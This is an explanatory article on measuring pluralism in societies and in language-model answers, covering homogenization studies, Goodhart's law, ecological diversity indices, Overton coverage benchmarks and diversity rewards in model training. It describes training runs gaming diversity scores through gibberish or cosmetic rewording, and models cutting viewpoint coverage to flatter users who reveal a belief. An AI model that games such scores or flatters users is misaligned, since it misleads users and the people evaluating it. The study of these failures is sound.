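# What happens when an AI system or a government optimizes a measure of pluralism

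## Pluralism as a warning sign and pluralism as a target

Pluralism is the coexistence, in one society, of different values, ways of life, viewpoints and institutions that people hold and act on. A pluralism metric is any number meant to measure pluralism in a country, a smaller group or an AI system's answers. Most researchers who compute these numbers want them to warn us if the world or the answers chatbots give are becoming uniform. When a government with a diversity target or a company training a model tries to raise the number, it may do so without increasing pluralism, because there are usually easier ways to raise it.

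The words "hold and act on" in that definition distinguish pluralism from variety. A shop with a thousand wallpaper patterns has a great deal of variety but no pluralism, because the choice of pattern doesn't change how anyone lives. Two villages whose people dress, eat and talk alike may still disagree about who can own land, who can marry whom and what the living owe the dead, which is pluralism with very little visible variety. The line isn't sharp, since a dialect or a headscarf is decoration to one person and a way of life to another. A rough test is whether people would change some part of how they live if the difference disappeared.

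In a hypothetical society of 1,000 people, five communities have 600, 200, 100, 50 and 50 members. Each has its own schools, its own way of settling disputes and its own idea of a good life. An official who wonders whether this society is becoming uniform could check the number of communities every year, or the largest community's share of the population. If the two smallest communities dissolve into the largest, the count drops from five to three, the largest share rises from 60% to 70%, and the official correctly learns that the society has become more uniform. A number used this way is an indicator. If the official's promotion then depends on the count, the count becomes an objective, meaning a number that someone acts to raise. From then on, a rise in the count may reflect only the official's efforts to raise it.

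### Why people want to measure it

The current interest comes mostly from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Hundreds of millions of people now bring their questions and drafts to a handful of these models. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) warns that language models could reduce the differences between people in language, perspective and reasoning, because they affect all three at once, whereas earlier tools changed particular tasks.

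Another worry is lock-in, a state in which values or institutions have become very hard to change. A society can recover if its range of views narrows for a decade, but once it locks in, it keeps its moral mistakes. A decline in diversity seems useful as an early warning of lock-in because alternatives become rare before they vanish, and others can take them up again while a few people still hold them.

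### Do language models narrow or widen what people get?

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", to a large set of language models, 25 of which they report in detail, and collected 50 answers per request from each. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts have similar lists, and computed the average similarity between answers, with 1 as the maximum. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, so switching chatbots to find a fresh idea helps less than one might expect.

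Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Randomly paired answers score 0.1 to 0.2, but those pairs respond to different requests, and Jiang and colleagues offer the figure only as a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison: pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceed 0.8. A good part of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same register. Some effect remains, because the original same-request pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted 750 time metaphors from newer models and found that 80.5% compared time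 to a river, while the rest were spread across many rarer images. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and without human answers to the same prompts, we can't tell whether the models are narrower than people.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 390 prompts in 13 languages to 23 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and compared the answers with a human baseline of about three volunteer-written answers per prompt. Average similarity was 0.857 between repeated answers from one model, 0.750 between answers from two different models and 0.657 between answers from two different people. The fair comparison is between different models and different people. That gap is 0.093, less than half the 0.200 gap between one model and different people, and it holds in every language except Basque. It is also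 less secure, because Davey and colleagues report it under only one embedding model, whereas they repeated the one-model comparison with other embedding models and with long answers cut short (the models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers).

Style seems to narrow as well. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, took 2,000 texts that people had written before ChatGPT's release, half Reddit posts and half research abstracts, and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish them. The rewrites mostly kept the content, and across all the study's datasets, 87% scored above 0.95 in similarity to their originals. The variance of writing complexity fell by 21 to 50% in the statistically significant cases, but it rose when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts.

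By the test above, this finding concerns surface variety more than pluralism, because people could all write sentences of the same complexity and still disagree about everything. Still, style carries traces of the writer. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess writers' party affiliation from their texts, and the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) dropped from 0.664 on the originals to 0.591 on the rewrites. The errors also leaned toward mistaking Republicans for Democrats.

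The main evidence on the other side comes from *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), which measured claims instead of wording. The researchers questioned 27 models, released between late 2022 and 2025, about 155 topics, split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. They scored diversity with an effective number, which is the number of equally common and wholly distinct claims that would give the same spread. In the later version of the study, this number rises over three years in every model family except Qwen. Yet every model scores below a modest baseline, the claims on up to 40 top pages of a Google search. The search baseline scores 3,110, while GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, scores 2,621. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, which suggests that greater capability does not automatically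 bring more diversity. For five of the eight countries they checked, the models' claims about local topics reflected the English Wikipedia more than the one in the local language.

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A model can give nearly the same answer each time to one prompt and still produce more distinct claims than its predecessor across two hundred differently worded prompts on a topic. Recent models look broad compared with older models but narrow compared with people or the open web. None of these numbers measures pluralism in the full sense, because seventy million claims about the Berlin Wall and free speech show what a reader could come across, but not which of those claims anyone believes or lives by.

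### The Lock-in Hypothesis: diversity as an indicator

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) comes somewhat closer to measuring people's convictions, because it measures the human side of the conversation. The researchers suspect a feedback loop in which models learn beliefs from people and repeat them back authoritatively, which makes people more confident. In this loop, the next model learns from these more confident people, and everyone ends up counting their own opinion as new evidence.

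Qiu and colleagues first show that such a loop can work in principle. In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. The people make their own noisy observations and talk only to the AI system. λ₁ is the weight the AI system gives to each person's stated belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI system's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone's estimate converges on the truth. Above 1, the probability of that is zero, and in simulations the group becomes certain of something false. Even low trust can be enough to exceed 1. In a society of 1,000 people, it takes weights of a little over 0.03 in each direction, though the researchers caution that people may trust a summary of a large crowd less than this calculation assumes.

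For real data they used WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a mirror site over a year. Software extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts as leaves and broad themes near the trunk. The main analysis keeps the 2.5% of concepts that bear most on morality, politics or religion. The score, which they call lineage diversity, works on pairs of concepts drawn at random from what users wrote:

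D = 1 − log E[ |T| / |T(u,v)| ] / log |T|

Here |T| is the size of the whole tree, T(u,v) is the smallest branch that contains both concepts u and v, and E is the average over pairs. Two unrelated concepts share no branch smaller than the whole tree, so their ratio is 1. D is 1 if every pair is unrelated and 0 if all the concepts are identical. Even a little repetition lowers D sharply. In a tree of 5.4 million concepts, if one pair in a hundred were identical and all the others unrelated, D would be about 0.3.

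The findings are mixed. Over the year, lineage diversity on the value-laden concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, the trend bent downward, as the loop predicts. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users estimated declines on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why the drops occur. People who raise fewer moral topics with a chatbot may also hold as many moral views as they did before.

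The lineage diversity score, D, had weaknesses, but its great advantage was that nobody was trying to change it. The users had never heard of it and no company had trained a model to raise it, so whatever caused the drops, nobody produced them on purpose. If a chatbot company now paid its engineers according to D, its chatbot could insert remarks about monarchy, usury and vegetarianism into conversations about abortion. Users would reply to some of these remarks, and D would rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

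### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, when he wrote about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) made the idea more precise in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and so permits only states of the world in which M passes some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing M breaks the link between G and M. Its severity depends on the optimization pressure, meaning how widely and how hard the system searches for ways to raise M. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants, which often occur together.

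Regressional Goodhart requires only measurement error. If M is G plus noise, selecting the highest M also selects for high noise. Suppose that true pluralism and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Then a society that scores ten points above average is, in expectation, five points above average in true pluralism, and the other five points are error. The claim counts of Wright and colleagues contain such errors because their software sometimes leaves a claim outside the group where it belongs (at a rate of 13.79% in one check), and each miss can be counted as a new idea. These errors do little harm in a survey of 27 models, but they do more if a developer trains 200 variants and releases the top scorer, which is likely to have one of the larger upward errors.

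Selection of this kind normally still helps, but the real improvement is smaller than the measured one. It can also do damage when none of the available changes is a real improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) includes a proposition about a system that repeatedly tests changes to itself and adopts whichever scores best. If every available change is slightly harmful and the test is noisy, each adopted change shows a gain on the test, while the score on a measure not used to choose the changes gradually falls. A team that used this method to raise its model's pluralism score would record a gain at every step while the model got worse.

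In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches cases where nobody has checked the metric. The embedding scores of Davey and colleagues illustrate this, although nobody was optimizing them. Two of the smallest models they tested, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, looked very diverse in Japanese and Basque. When the researchers read the answers, they found incoherent strings of characters, which resemble one another less than sensible sentences do. Of the 253 pairs of different models, only eight were less alike than two humans, and all eight included a tiny model that produced gibberish outside English. Low similarity is some evidence of different ideas among coherent texts, but an optimizer that pushed similarity as low as possible would probably produce gibberish.

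Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's own intervention moves the metric by a path that bypasses the goal. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt. The strongest, which told the model to be a poet known for startling imagery, more than tripled one embedding measure of diversity, from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant in their test. There was some sign of real change, since the most common idea's share fell from 0.48 to about 0.35 among the answers that could count as having one clear idea. The share of answers that fitted no idea roughly doubled, which makes both the number of ideas and the most common idea's share harder to interpret. But most of the rise in the embedding measure was not matched by a rise in the number of ideas. In the example of the five communities,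 if towns with more communities tend to have shop signs in more languages, an official can raise the number of languages by buying signs, without adding any communities.

Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with their own aims. Suppose the government of the five communities wants more communities, so it announces a council seat for each registered one. The leaders of the largest community can register its 600 members as six associations of 100. The count rises from five to ten and the largest community gets six of the ten seats, but everyone lives as before. Manheim and Garrabrant connect cases like this to the story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people started farming cobras, though they express some doubt that it happened. An incentive isn't strictly necessary. In a case they associate with Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald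 Campbell, people know which metric the regulator will use and arrange matters beforehand so that the regulator's choices serve them.

### Who does the gaming

Regressional, extremal and causal effects can all arise with only one party, the optimizer, which can game the measure without intending to. A training procedure that adjusts a model thousands of times to raise its diversity score will arrive at gibberish or odd vocabulary if those score well, and a ministry that sincerely wants pluralism can make the same mistake with its shop signs. Adversarial effects come from the people or firms being measured, who have to know or guess what counts and usually game the measure deliberately.

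Keeping the formula secret may stop the leaders of the 600, who cannot register six associations to satisfy a rule they don't know about. It does very little against a training run, which can raise the score without the formula because it gets a score back after every attempt. Both kinds of gaming can also occur in the same organization. If a law required AI companies to publish a pluralism score for their models, each company would have a commercial interest in the result and a powerful optimizer to improve it.

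## What the indices count, and what each would have an optimizer do

A law that made companies publish a pluralism score would have to specify a formula, and every such formula depends on three choices: what counts as a type (a religion, a party, a claim, one answer from a chatbot), how much weight each type gets, and how similar the types are taken to be. These choices often matter less when the score is only an indicator, because most sensible formulas give lower scores as a society becomes uniform. They matter much more when the score is an objective, because different formulas reach their highest values in very different states of the world. A little arithmetic is usually enough to find those states before anyone starts optimizing.

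### Hill numbers

Many of the formulas that people now apply to AI come from ecology, where researchers have disagreed about how to measure diversity since the middle of the twentieth century. The standard family is the Hill numbers. If pᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to type i, the Hill number of order q is

D_q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₙ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

Somebody has to choose the order q, a number from 0 upwards that sets how much rare types matter. At order 0 the formula counts the types, so a community of 50 matters as much as a community of 600. At order 1 the formula divides by zero, so its limit, the exponential of the Shannon entropy, takes its place. Order 2 gives one divided by the probability that two people drawn at random belong to the same type. At infinite order only the largest type matters, and the result is one divided by its share. Every order gives an effective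 number, so n equally large groups score n.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) lists the axioms that ecologists want a diversity measure to satisfy, for example that the order in which species are listed doesn't affect the result. When all types are completely dissimilar, only the Hill numbers satisfy these axioms, so choosing a formula mostly means choosing q.

The five communities of 600, 200, 100, 50 and 50 people have shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The squares of these shares add up to 0.415, and 1/0.415 is 2.41, so at order 2 this society is as diverse as one with about 2.4 equal communities. The table compares it with four other ways of dividing the same 1,000 people.

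| Community sizes | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600, 200, 100, 50, 50 | 5 | 3.18 | 2.41 | 1.67 |
| 700, 200, 100 | 3 | 2.23 | 1.85 | 1.43 |
| 400, 400, 200 | 3 | 2.87 | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| 996, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The row with 700, 200 and 100 shows the society after its two smallest communities have merged into the largest. The value in every column falls, so an official who watches only the number gets the right warning whichever order the statistics office picked.

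An official who has to raise the number would aim for the row with five equal communities, which gives the maximum at every order above 0. To get there, the majority has to lose two thirds of its members. At order 2, the most effective single step is always to move someone from the largest community to the smallest. If 100 people leave the majority for one of the communities of 50, the index rises from 2.41 to 3.08. It rises by the same amount whether they leave because they converted or because the government closed their schools.

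The index would also rise if members of the majority left the country, because the formula uses only relative shares. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) points out that a well-mixed forest keeps its diversity when half of it burns down. In the five communities, a government that expelled 400 members of the majority and changed nothing else would raise the order-2 index from 2.41 to 3.79.

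Order 0 measures only the number of communities, so an official judged by it has no reason to interfere with the majority, but also no reason to care if four communities shrink to one person each. At higher orders, the official may even let small communities disappear. With communities of 400, 400 and 200, two of the original five are gone, yet the order-2 index is higher than at the start because the remaining communities are closer in size. Fully maximizing the index would keep all five, but few governments can rearrange a population at will, and most have to settle for whichever nearby distribution scores best. Leinster and Meckes leave open how to maximize diversity when one can change the starting distribution only slightly.

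All of this assumes a fixed list of communities. An optimizer that can redraw the list can improve its score more easily by splitting groups.

### An index that counts similarity

Hill numbers treat any two types as having nothing in common, so a meadow with ten species of grass scores the same as a meadow with ten dramatically different plants. One remedy is an index that Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold introduced in 2012. It needs a similarity matrix Z, a table in which the entry Zᵢⱼ gives the likeness of types i and j, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). At order 2 the index is

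D = 1 / (sum over all i and j of pᵢ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ)

The sum is the average similarity between two people drawn at random, and the index is one divided by that average. If every type is similar only to itself, the index reduces to the Hill number of order 2. Merging or separating identical types does not change the index, so the leaders of the 600 gain nothing from registering six associations, as long as whoever fills in the table recognizes the six as copies.

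Leinster's book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) does not assume any particular measure of similarity. For species, the measure could be genetic, evolutionary or functional. Human communities can be compared in even more ways, such as by language, inheritance rules or survey answers, and two communities that are close on one of these may be far apart on another.

Maximizing the index can require drastic changes to a society. Consider a hypothetical society of three communities. A and C have little in common, and their similarity is 0.2. B lives between them and shares customs with both, so its similarity to each is 0.7. If the three are equally large, drawing two people at random gives nine equally likely ordered pairs of communities. Three pair a community with itself (similarity 1), four pair B with a neighbour (0.7), and two pair A with C (0.2). The average similarity is 6.2/9, or 0.689,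 and the index is 1.45.

If B is empty and A and C each make up half the population, the average similarity is 0.6 and the index is 1.67, the highest possible score for any division of the population. A member of A or C has an average similarity of 0.6 to the people in this society, whereas a new member of B would have 0.7. Anyone who joins B therefore raises the average similarity, so an optimizer with full control leaves B empty.

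Changing the order, q, doesn't help B. *A maximum entropy theorem with applications to the measurement of biodiversity* (Leinster, 2009) proves that for any similarity matrix, some distribution maximizes the index at all orders at once, and that the maximum value is the same at every order. Leinster and Meckes give a simpler proof and a method for finding every such distribution. For A, B and C, the maximizing distribution is half, nothing and half at every order above 0. The argument over whether to favour rare or common types is an argument about q, so its outcome doesn't change B's share under a perfect optimizer.

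Whether B keeps any members depends on the similarity table. In this example, it keeps some only if its similarity to its neighbours is below 0.6, halfway between 1 and the 0.2 between A and C. At 0.55, the best division gives B a tenth of the population. The difference between 0.55 and 0.7 is small, and nobody knows how to measure similarity precisely. A value of 0.7 is also not unusually high for things that differ, at least by one common method. In the study of time metaphors by Schaeffer and colleagues, embeddings gave pairs of answers with different ideas a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

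The optimizer eliminates more types when the chain is longer. Suppose five villages lie along a road, and the table treats neighbouring villages as identical and all other pairs as wholly different. Leinster and Meckes show that with such a yes-or-no table, maximum diversity equals the size of the largest set of types in which no two count as identical. Here that set is the first, third and fifth villages. The optimizer divides everyone among those three, and the second and fourth villages disappear.

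Leinster and Meckes expect such results to sound shocking, but defend them. They imagine a forest with one species of oak and ten species of pine, all equally common. Adding an eleventh pine species makes the forest even more pine-dominated, so it seems reasonable that diversity should fall. Removing that species should then raise it. They add that anyone who objects to losing a species is assuming that the distinctions between species are very valuable, and can build this assumption into the table by using low similarities.

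This is persuasive for trees. For communities, the answer depends entirely on the table, where someone has to put a number on how much B's difference from A is worth. Software that compares texts or surveys can't settle that. The formula also leaves out anything B does for the others. If B's members are the only people who can speak to both A and C, the optimizer raises the index by removing the society's interpreters.

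A designer can rule out such losses in advance. Leinster and Meckes prove that the maximum keeps every type if the similarities are low enough, for instance if each type's similarities to all the others add up to less than 1 (B's add up to 1.4). It also keeps every type if the similarities come from a tree, such as a family tree of species or languages, and no two types are identical. The lineage diversity score of Qiu and colleagues uses similarities of this kind. The score is a rescaled logarithm of the order-2 index, and the similarity of two concepts is one over the size of the smallest branch that contains both. An optimizer of that score with full control over what users write would have them mention every leaf of the tree.

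But nothing on a tree can lie between two other things, so the designer has to put B on A's branch or on C's. If the designer puts B with A, and sets their similarity to each other at 0.7 and to C at 0.2, the best division gives A and B about 28% each and C about 45%. B's share rises from zero to more than a quarter of the population because the designer ignored most of what B shares with C.

### Scoring a set of answers

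A chatbot's answers don't come in ready-made categories like species, so some researchers score their diversity without using categories. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) proposes an index of the same name for machine learning. The index treats every answer in a sample as its own type with equal weight, and the user supplies only a function that gives the similarity of any two answers. The matrix of these similarities is divided by the number of answers, and the score is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues. Roughly, the eigenvalues show how the variation among the answers is divided between independent directions. If all the answers are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1. If n answers have nothing in common, the n eigenvalues are equal, so the score is n.

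Friedman and Dieng tried the score on image captions, using shared words and phrases as the measure of similarity. Five captions by different people scored 4.88 on average, so they were almost entirely dissimilar. Five captions that a model produced by beam search, a standard way of finding likely sentences, scored about three.

The Vendi Score is related to the Leinster–Cobbold index, but optimizing it can preserve a community that optimizing the other would eliminate. With the same similarities as before, communities A, B and C score 2.06 when they are equal in size, and removing B lowers the score to 1.96. In Friedman and Dieng's version for types of unequal size, the score is highest, at about 2.10, when B has about a fifth of the population. The optimizer keeps B because B's position isn't simply a blend of A's and C's, and even a small independent direction affects the eigenvalues used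 to calculate the score, whereas the order-2 Leinster–Cobbold index depends only on the average similarity.

They can give different rankings on real data too. Chemists often score molecule generators by one minus the average similarity of their molecules, which ranks samples the same way as the order-2 index when every molecule has equal weight. Friedman and Dieng compared eight generators and found that a simple statistical model was among the most diverse by this measure, at 0.871, above the original dataset's 0.855. It had the lowest Vendi Score, at 250.9, while the other generators scored between 475 and 537. The model had produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules, but the clusters were different enough from one another to keep the average similarity low. A chemist who selected generators by average similarity could easily have picked one that produced many near-duplicates.

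The similarity function matters as much as the formula. Friedman and Dieng scored the diversity of bedroom pictures from three image generators in two ways. One used features from an image-recognition network, which capture something of what a picture shows, and the other used raw pixels, which mostly capture light and colour. StyleGAN ranked first by the network's features and last by pixels. A team that trained for pixel diversity could raise its score by varying the lighting and keeping the same furniture.

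Friedman and Dieng concede that an overly sensitive similarity function makes every sample look diverse, and that random noise can score very high because the score compares the answers only with one another. They therefore advise using the score alongside a measure of quality. This advice is harder to follow under optimization than in a survey, because the quality measure must then withstand optimization too. Pasarkar and Dieng, who extend the Vendi Score to other orders, stress that the scores are differentiable, meaning that software can calculate how a small change to each item would alter the score. A developer can therefore already put a Vendi score directly into a training objective. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend the scores for enforcing diversity as well as measuring it, and they use them this way in simulations of a small molecule.

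### Comparing answers with people's views

Noise scores well because the answers don't have to reflect what people think. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralism for AI systems, all of which tie the answers to people's views. They are Overton pluralism, distributional pluralism and steerable pluralism, which is the ability to take on a given perspective on request.

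Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A model is Overton-pluralistic if it presents all the reasonable answers to a question. In practice, models present only some of them, so researchers measure Overton coverage, the share of reasonable viewpoints that a model's response represents.

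A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if it gives each answer as often as that population does. Suppose 60% of a country's people think courts should settle family disputes, 30% prefer village elders and 10% prefer religious judges. A model that matches them perfectly recommends courts in 60 of every 100 conversations, elders in 30 and religious judges in 10. Each user hears only one view, and most hear the majority's, whereas a model with full Overton coverage describes all three views to every user.

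The distributional measure compares the model with the population, so it doesn't measure how diverse the population is. If everybody in the country came to prefer courts, a model that always recommended courts would have a perfect score. The score can also improve because people's views move toward the model's, rather than the reverse. The feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues describe would have this effect. A company that regularly surveyed its own users and compared them with its chatbot might see the match improve for this reason without intending it.

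Sorensen and colleagues raise other problems with matching. A model that matches a population often repeats that population's common opinions, even the harmful ones. For a general chatbot, it's unclear which population to match, and for many open-ended questions there may be no data on how often people give each answer.

Overton coverage is the fraction of reasonable viewpoints that an answer includes. An optimizer can raise it by adding viewpoints to the answer. A company that also has a say in which viewpoints count as reasonable can raise it by shortening that list. If an answer includes two of five reasonable viewpoints, its coverage is 0.4. If a panel then decides that two of the missing viewpoints are unreasonable, the same answer includes two of three and scores 0.67.

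Coverage alone also doesn't penalize extra views, so an answer listing every conceivable opinion would get the maximum score. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers should pair coverage with validity, a check that people actually support the views in the answer or regard them as defensible. The score then depends on who supplied the list of views and on the rule for deciding when two phrasings express the same view. If software does the judging, researchers need to compare its judgments with people's, particularly for perspectives unfamiliar to it. Sorensen and colleagues mention a related danger, false balance, in which a badly drawn window presents a fringe claim as equal to a well-supported one.

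Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, avoid part of this difficulty by asking people how well an answer represents their own view. In their study, OvertonBench, 1,208 participants, representative of the US population, rated answers from eight language models to 60 questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues then clustered the ratings into opinion groups and counted an answer as covering a group if the rating passed a threshold of 4.0. An answer's score is the fraction of groups it covers. The models averaged 0.35 to 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 the highest, so on average an answer left more than half of the groups uncovered.

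The method has an advantage over a researcher's checklist, because the people who hold a view decide whether an answer represents it well. An optimizer could still exploit the scoring somewhat. Every group counts equally, whatever its size, and a rating of 4.1 counts as much as a rating of 4.8. An answer that four of five groups rate 4.8 and the fifth rates 3.9 scores 0.8, while a blander answer that all five rate 4.1 scores 1.0, though four of the groups like it less. Vague, friendly wording might be enough to earn those ratings. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also built an automated version that closely reproduces the human judgments, which makes it practical to train a model on the score.

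*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* presents PluralEval, a benchmark that breaks natural crowd responses into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. A community with twenty arguments for its position therefore gets twenty times the weight of a community with one firm conviction. In the paper's tests, coverage fell systematically when the user revealed a belief, which is a form of flattery. If a regulator tested only neutral questions, a company's model could have excellent coverage on the test and much less in conversations with people who have already said what they think.

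*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares a model's outputs with individual human responses rather than predefined categories. This can reveal kinds of events or relationships that models leave out of their stories. The human responses include several ways of expressing similar content, so wording also counts, and an optimizer could make some progress by varying it.

### A diversity index in regulation

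In 2003 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, loosened its limits on owning newspapers, television stations and radio stations in the same local market. To decide where limits were still necessary, it devised a Diversity Index modeled on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which antitrust authorities use to measure market concentration. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of the owners' percentage shares, which equals 10,000 divided by the order-2 Hill number. A lower score means more diversity, and the five communities would score 4,150.

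The FCC used owners as its types, and its index treated any two owners as wholly different, whatever they broadcast. The FCC based the weights on a survey of where people got their news. Television received 33.8%, newspapers 28.8%, radio 24.9% and the internet 12.5%. But within each medium, the FCC gave every outlet the same share regardless of its audience.

The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reviewed the rules in *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004). It did not object in principle to starting from an antitrust formula, but it rejected the weights and sent the cross-ownership limits back to the FCC. The majority thought the internet's weight was too high, since much of the local news online came from the websites of newspapers and television stations that the index already counted. It also found it inconsistent to weight each medium by how much people used it but ignore how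 much they used each outlet within it. In New York, the equal shares meant that a community college's television station counted as contributing more to viewpoint diversity than the New York Times company, which owned the newspaper and a radio station. The court wrote that accepting this would mean having to "abandon both logic and reality".

The FCC used equal shares because it wanted to measure which outlets were available, and a station with few viewers can still carry an unpopular view later. That is a defensible idea of pluralism, but it doesn't fit with using a survey to weight each medium as a whole. Equal shares would also have been very easy to exploit. If a city has ten television stations with separate owners who own nothing else, each has a share of 3.38%, and together they add 114 points to the index. Ten more stations with new owners and hardly any viewers would cut that to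 57.

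## Cosmetic variation: differences that change only the surface

Suppose the ten new television stations all broadcast the same news bulletin, each with its own presenter and studio. An index that compared the stations by their pictures would count ten different bulletins, but a viewer who watched all ten would learn nothing new after the first. This is cosmetic variation, or difference that a metric counts but that doesn't change what people value, believe or do. People may enjoy it, but it isn't pluralism, and it is usually the easiest way to raise a diversity score.

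The test, a fuller version of the rough one for pluralism, is whether anyone would choose, believe or act differently if the difference vanished. Reactions to the change itself don't count, because almost any change makes somebody act differently. For example, a painter might lose an order when shop signs become uniform. It also matters which side changes. If a minority adopted the majority's day of rest, its members might lose their only day for worship, but if the majority adopted the minority's day, the minority would worship as before. A difference is cosmetic only if nothing important changes whichever side adopts the other's practice.

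Nobody holds an AI system's answers as convictions, so the test for these answers is whether a reader who received one instead of another would choose, believe or act differently. Two poems that compare time to a river in different words would probably affect a reader the same way. Advising a family to consult the village elders instead of a court could change how they settle a quarrel.

### The same method in different words

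The cleanest experiment on cosmetic variation is in mathematics, where software can check answers. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares surface differences between solutions with differences in approach. It treats two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools (algebra or geometry, for instance), in how they set up the problem, or in their viewpoint. Differences in wording, notation and layout count as surface differences.

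For each of 20 problems, the researchers selected four pairs of correct solutions written by language models. They judged that two of the pairs shared an approach and two did not. Seventeen people with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field then labelled the 80 pairs, with two people labelling each pair. The two labellers agreed on 80% of the pairs, whereas random guessing would have produced agreement on about half. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so even mathematically trained people often disagree about whether two solutions use the same method.

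Lee and colleagues compared these labels with two common measures, overlap in two-word sequences and distance between embeddings. Both measures made errors in both directions. In one example, two solutions used the discriminant, a quantity that shows how many real roots a quadratic equation has, but did the algebra differently. Both measures put them farther apart than two solutions that used different methods but similar notation.

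Correct solutions to one problem share a lot of material, such as restated conditions and standard first steps, which makes different methods look alike. Paraphrasing can also make solutions that use the same method look different. Lee and colleagues generated versions of the solutions that kept the method and changed only local details, for example by writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. After these changes, pairs with the same approach were farther apart than the original pairs with different approaches. A model rewarded for distance could therefore gain more by rearranging an equation than by finding a second method.

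To study solutions in bulk, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort them into groups by approach. This judge agreed with the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It contradicted only 2 of the 64 labels on which both annotators agreed. The other 10 disagreements were among the 16 pairs that had divided the annotators and that Lee and colleagues had settled themselves, so the judge did no better than chance on hard cases. In early trials, language models tended to treat a change of notation or layout as a new approach. Lee and colleagues listed such differences in the final instructions and told the judge to group solutions together when in doubt.

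Lee and colleagues tested five existing diversity measures against the judge's groups. All were fairly good at distinguishing a set of solutions with one approach from a set with two, but much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four. A developer could still use such a measure to detect that a model had collapsed into a single method, but it would be of little help in trying to add a fourth.

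### Training for diversity

Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct answers tends to make its solutions more alike, so some researchers add a reward for diversity. Lee and colleagues tested three such methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. DQO rewards solutions whose embeddings are far apart, one version of DIVER rewards solutions that share little wording, and another rewards equations that don't appear in the model's other solutions. The table gives the average number of distinct approaches the judge found in 16 correct solutions to a problem.

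| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

Every kind of training reduced the number of approaches. On the 7B model, all three diversity methods ended with fewer approaches than ordinary training, which had no diversity reward. On the 3B model, two of the three did slightly better than ordinary training, but the difference was within the noise. Over three repeated runs, ordinary training averaged 1.71, DQO 1.69 and the equation version of DIVER 1.75, with standard deviations of roughly 0.1. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, both methods fell slightly below ordinary training.

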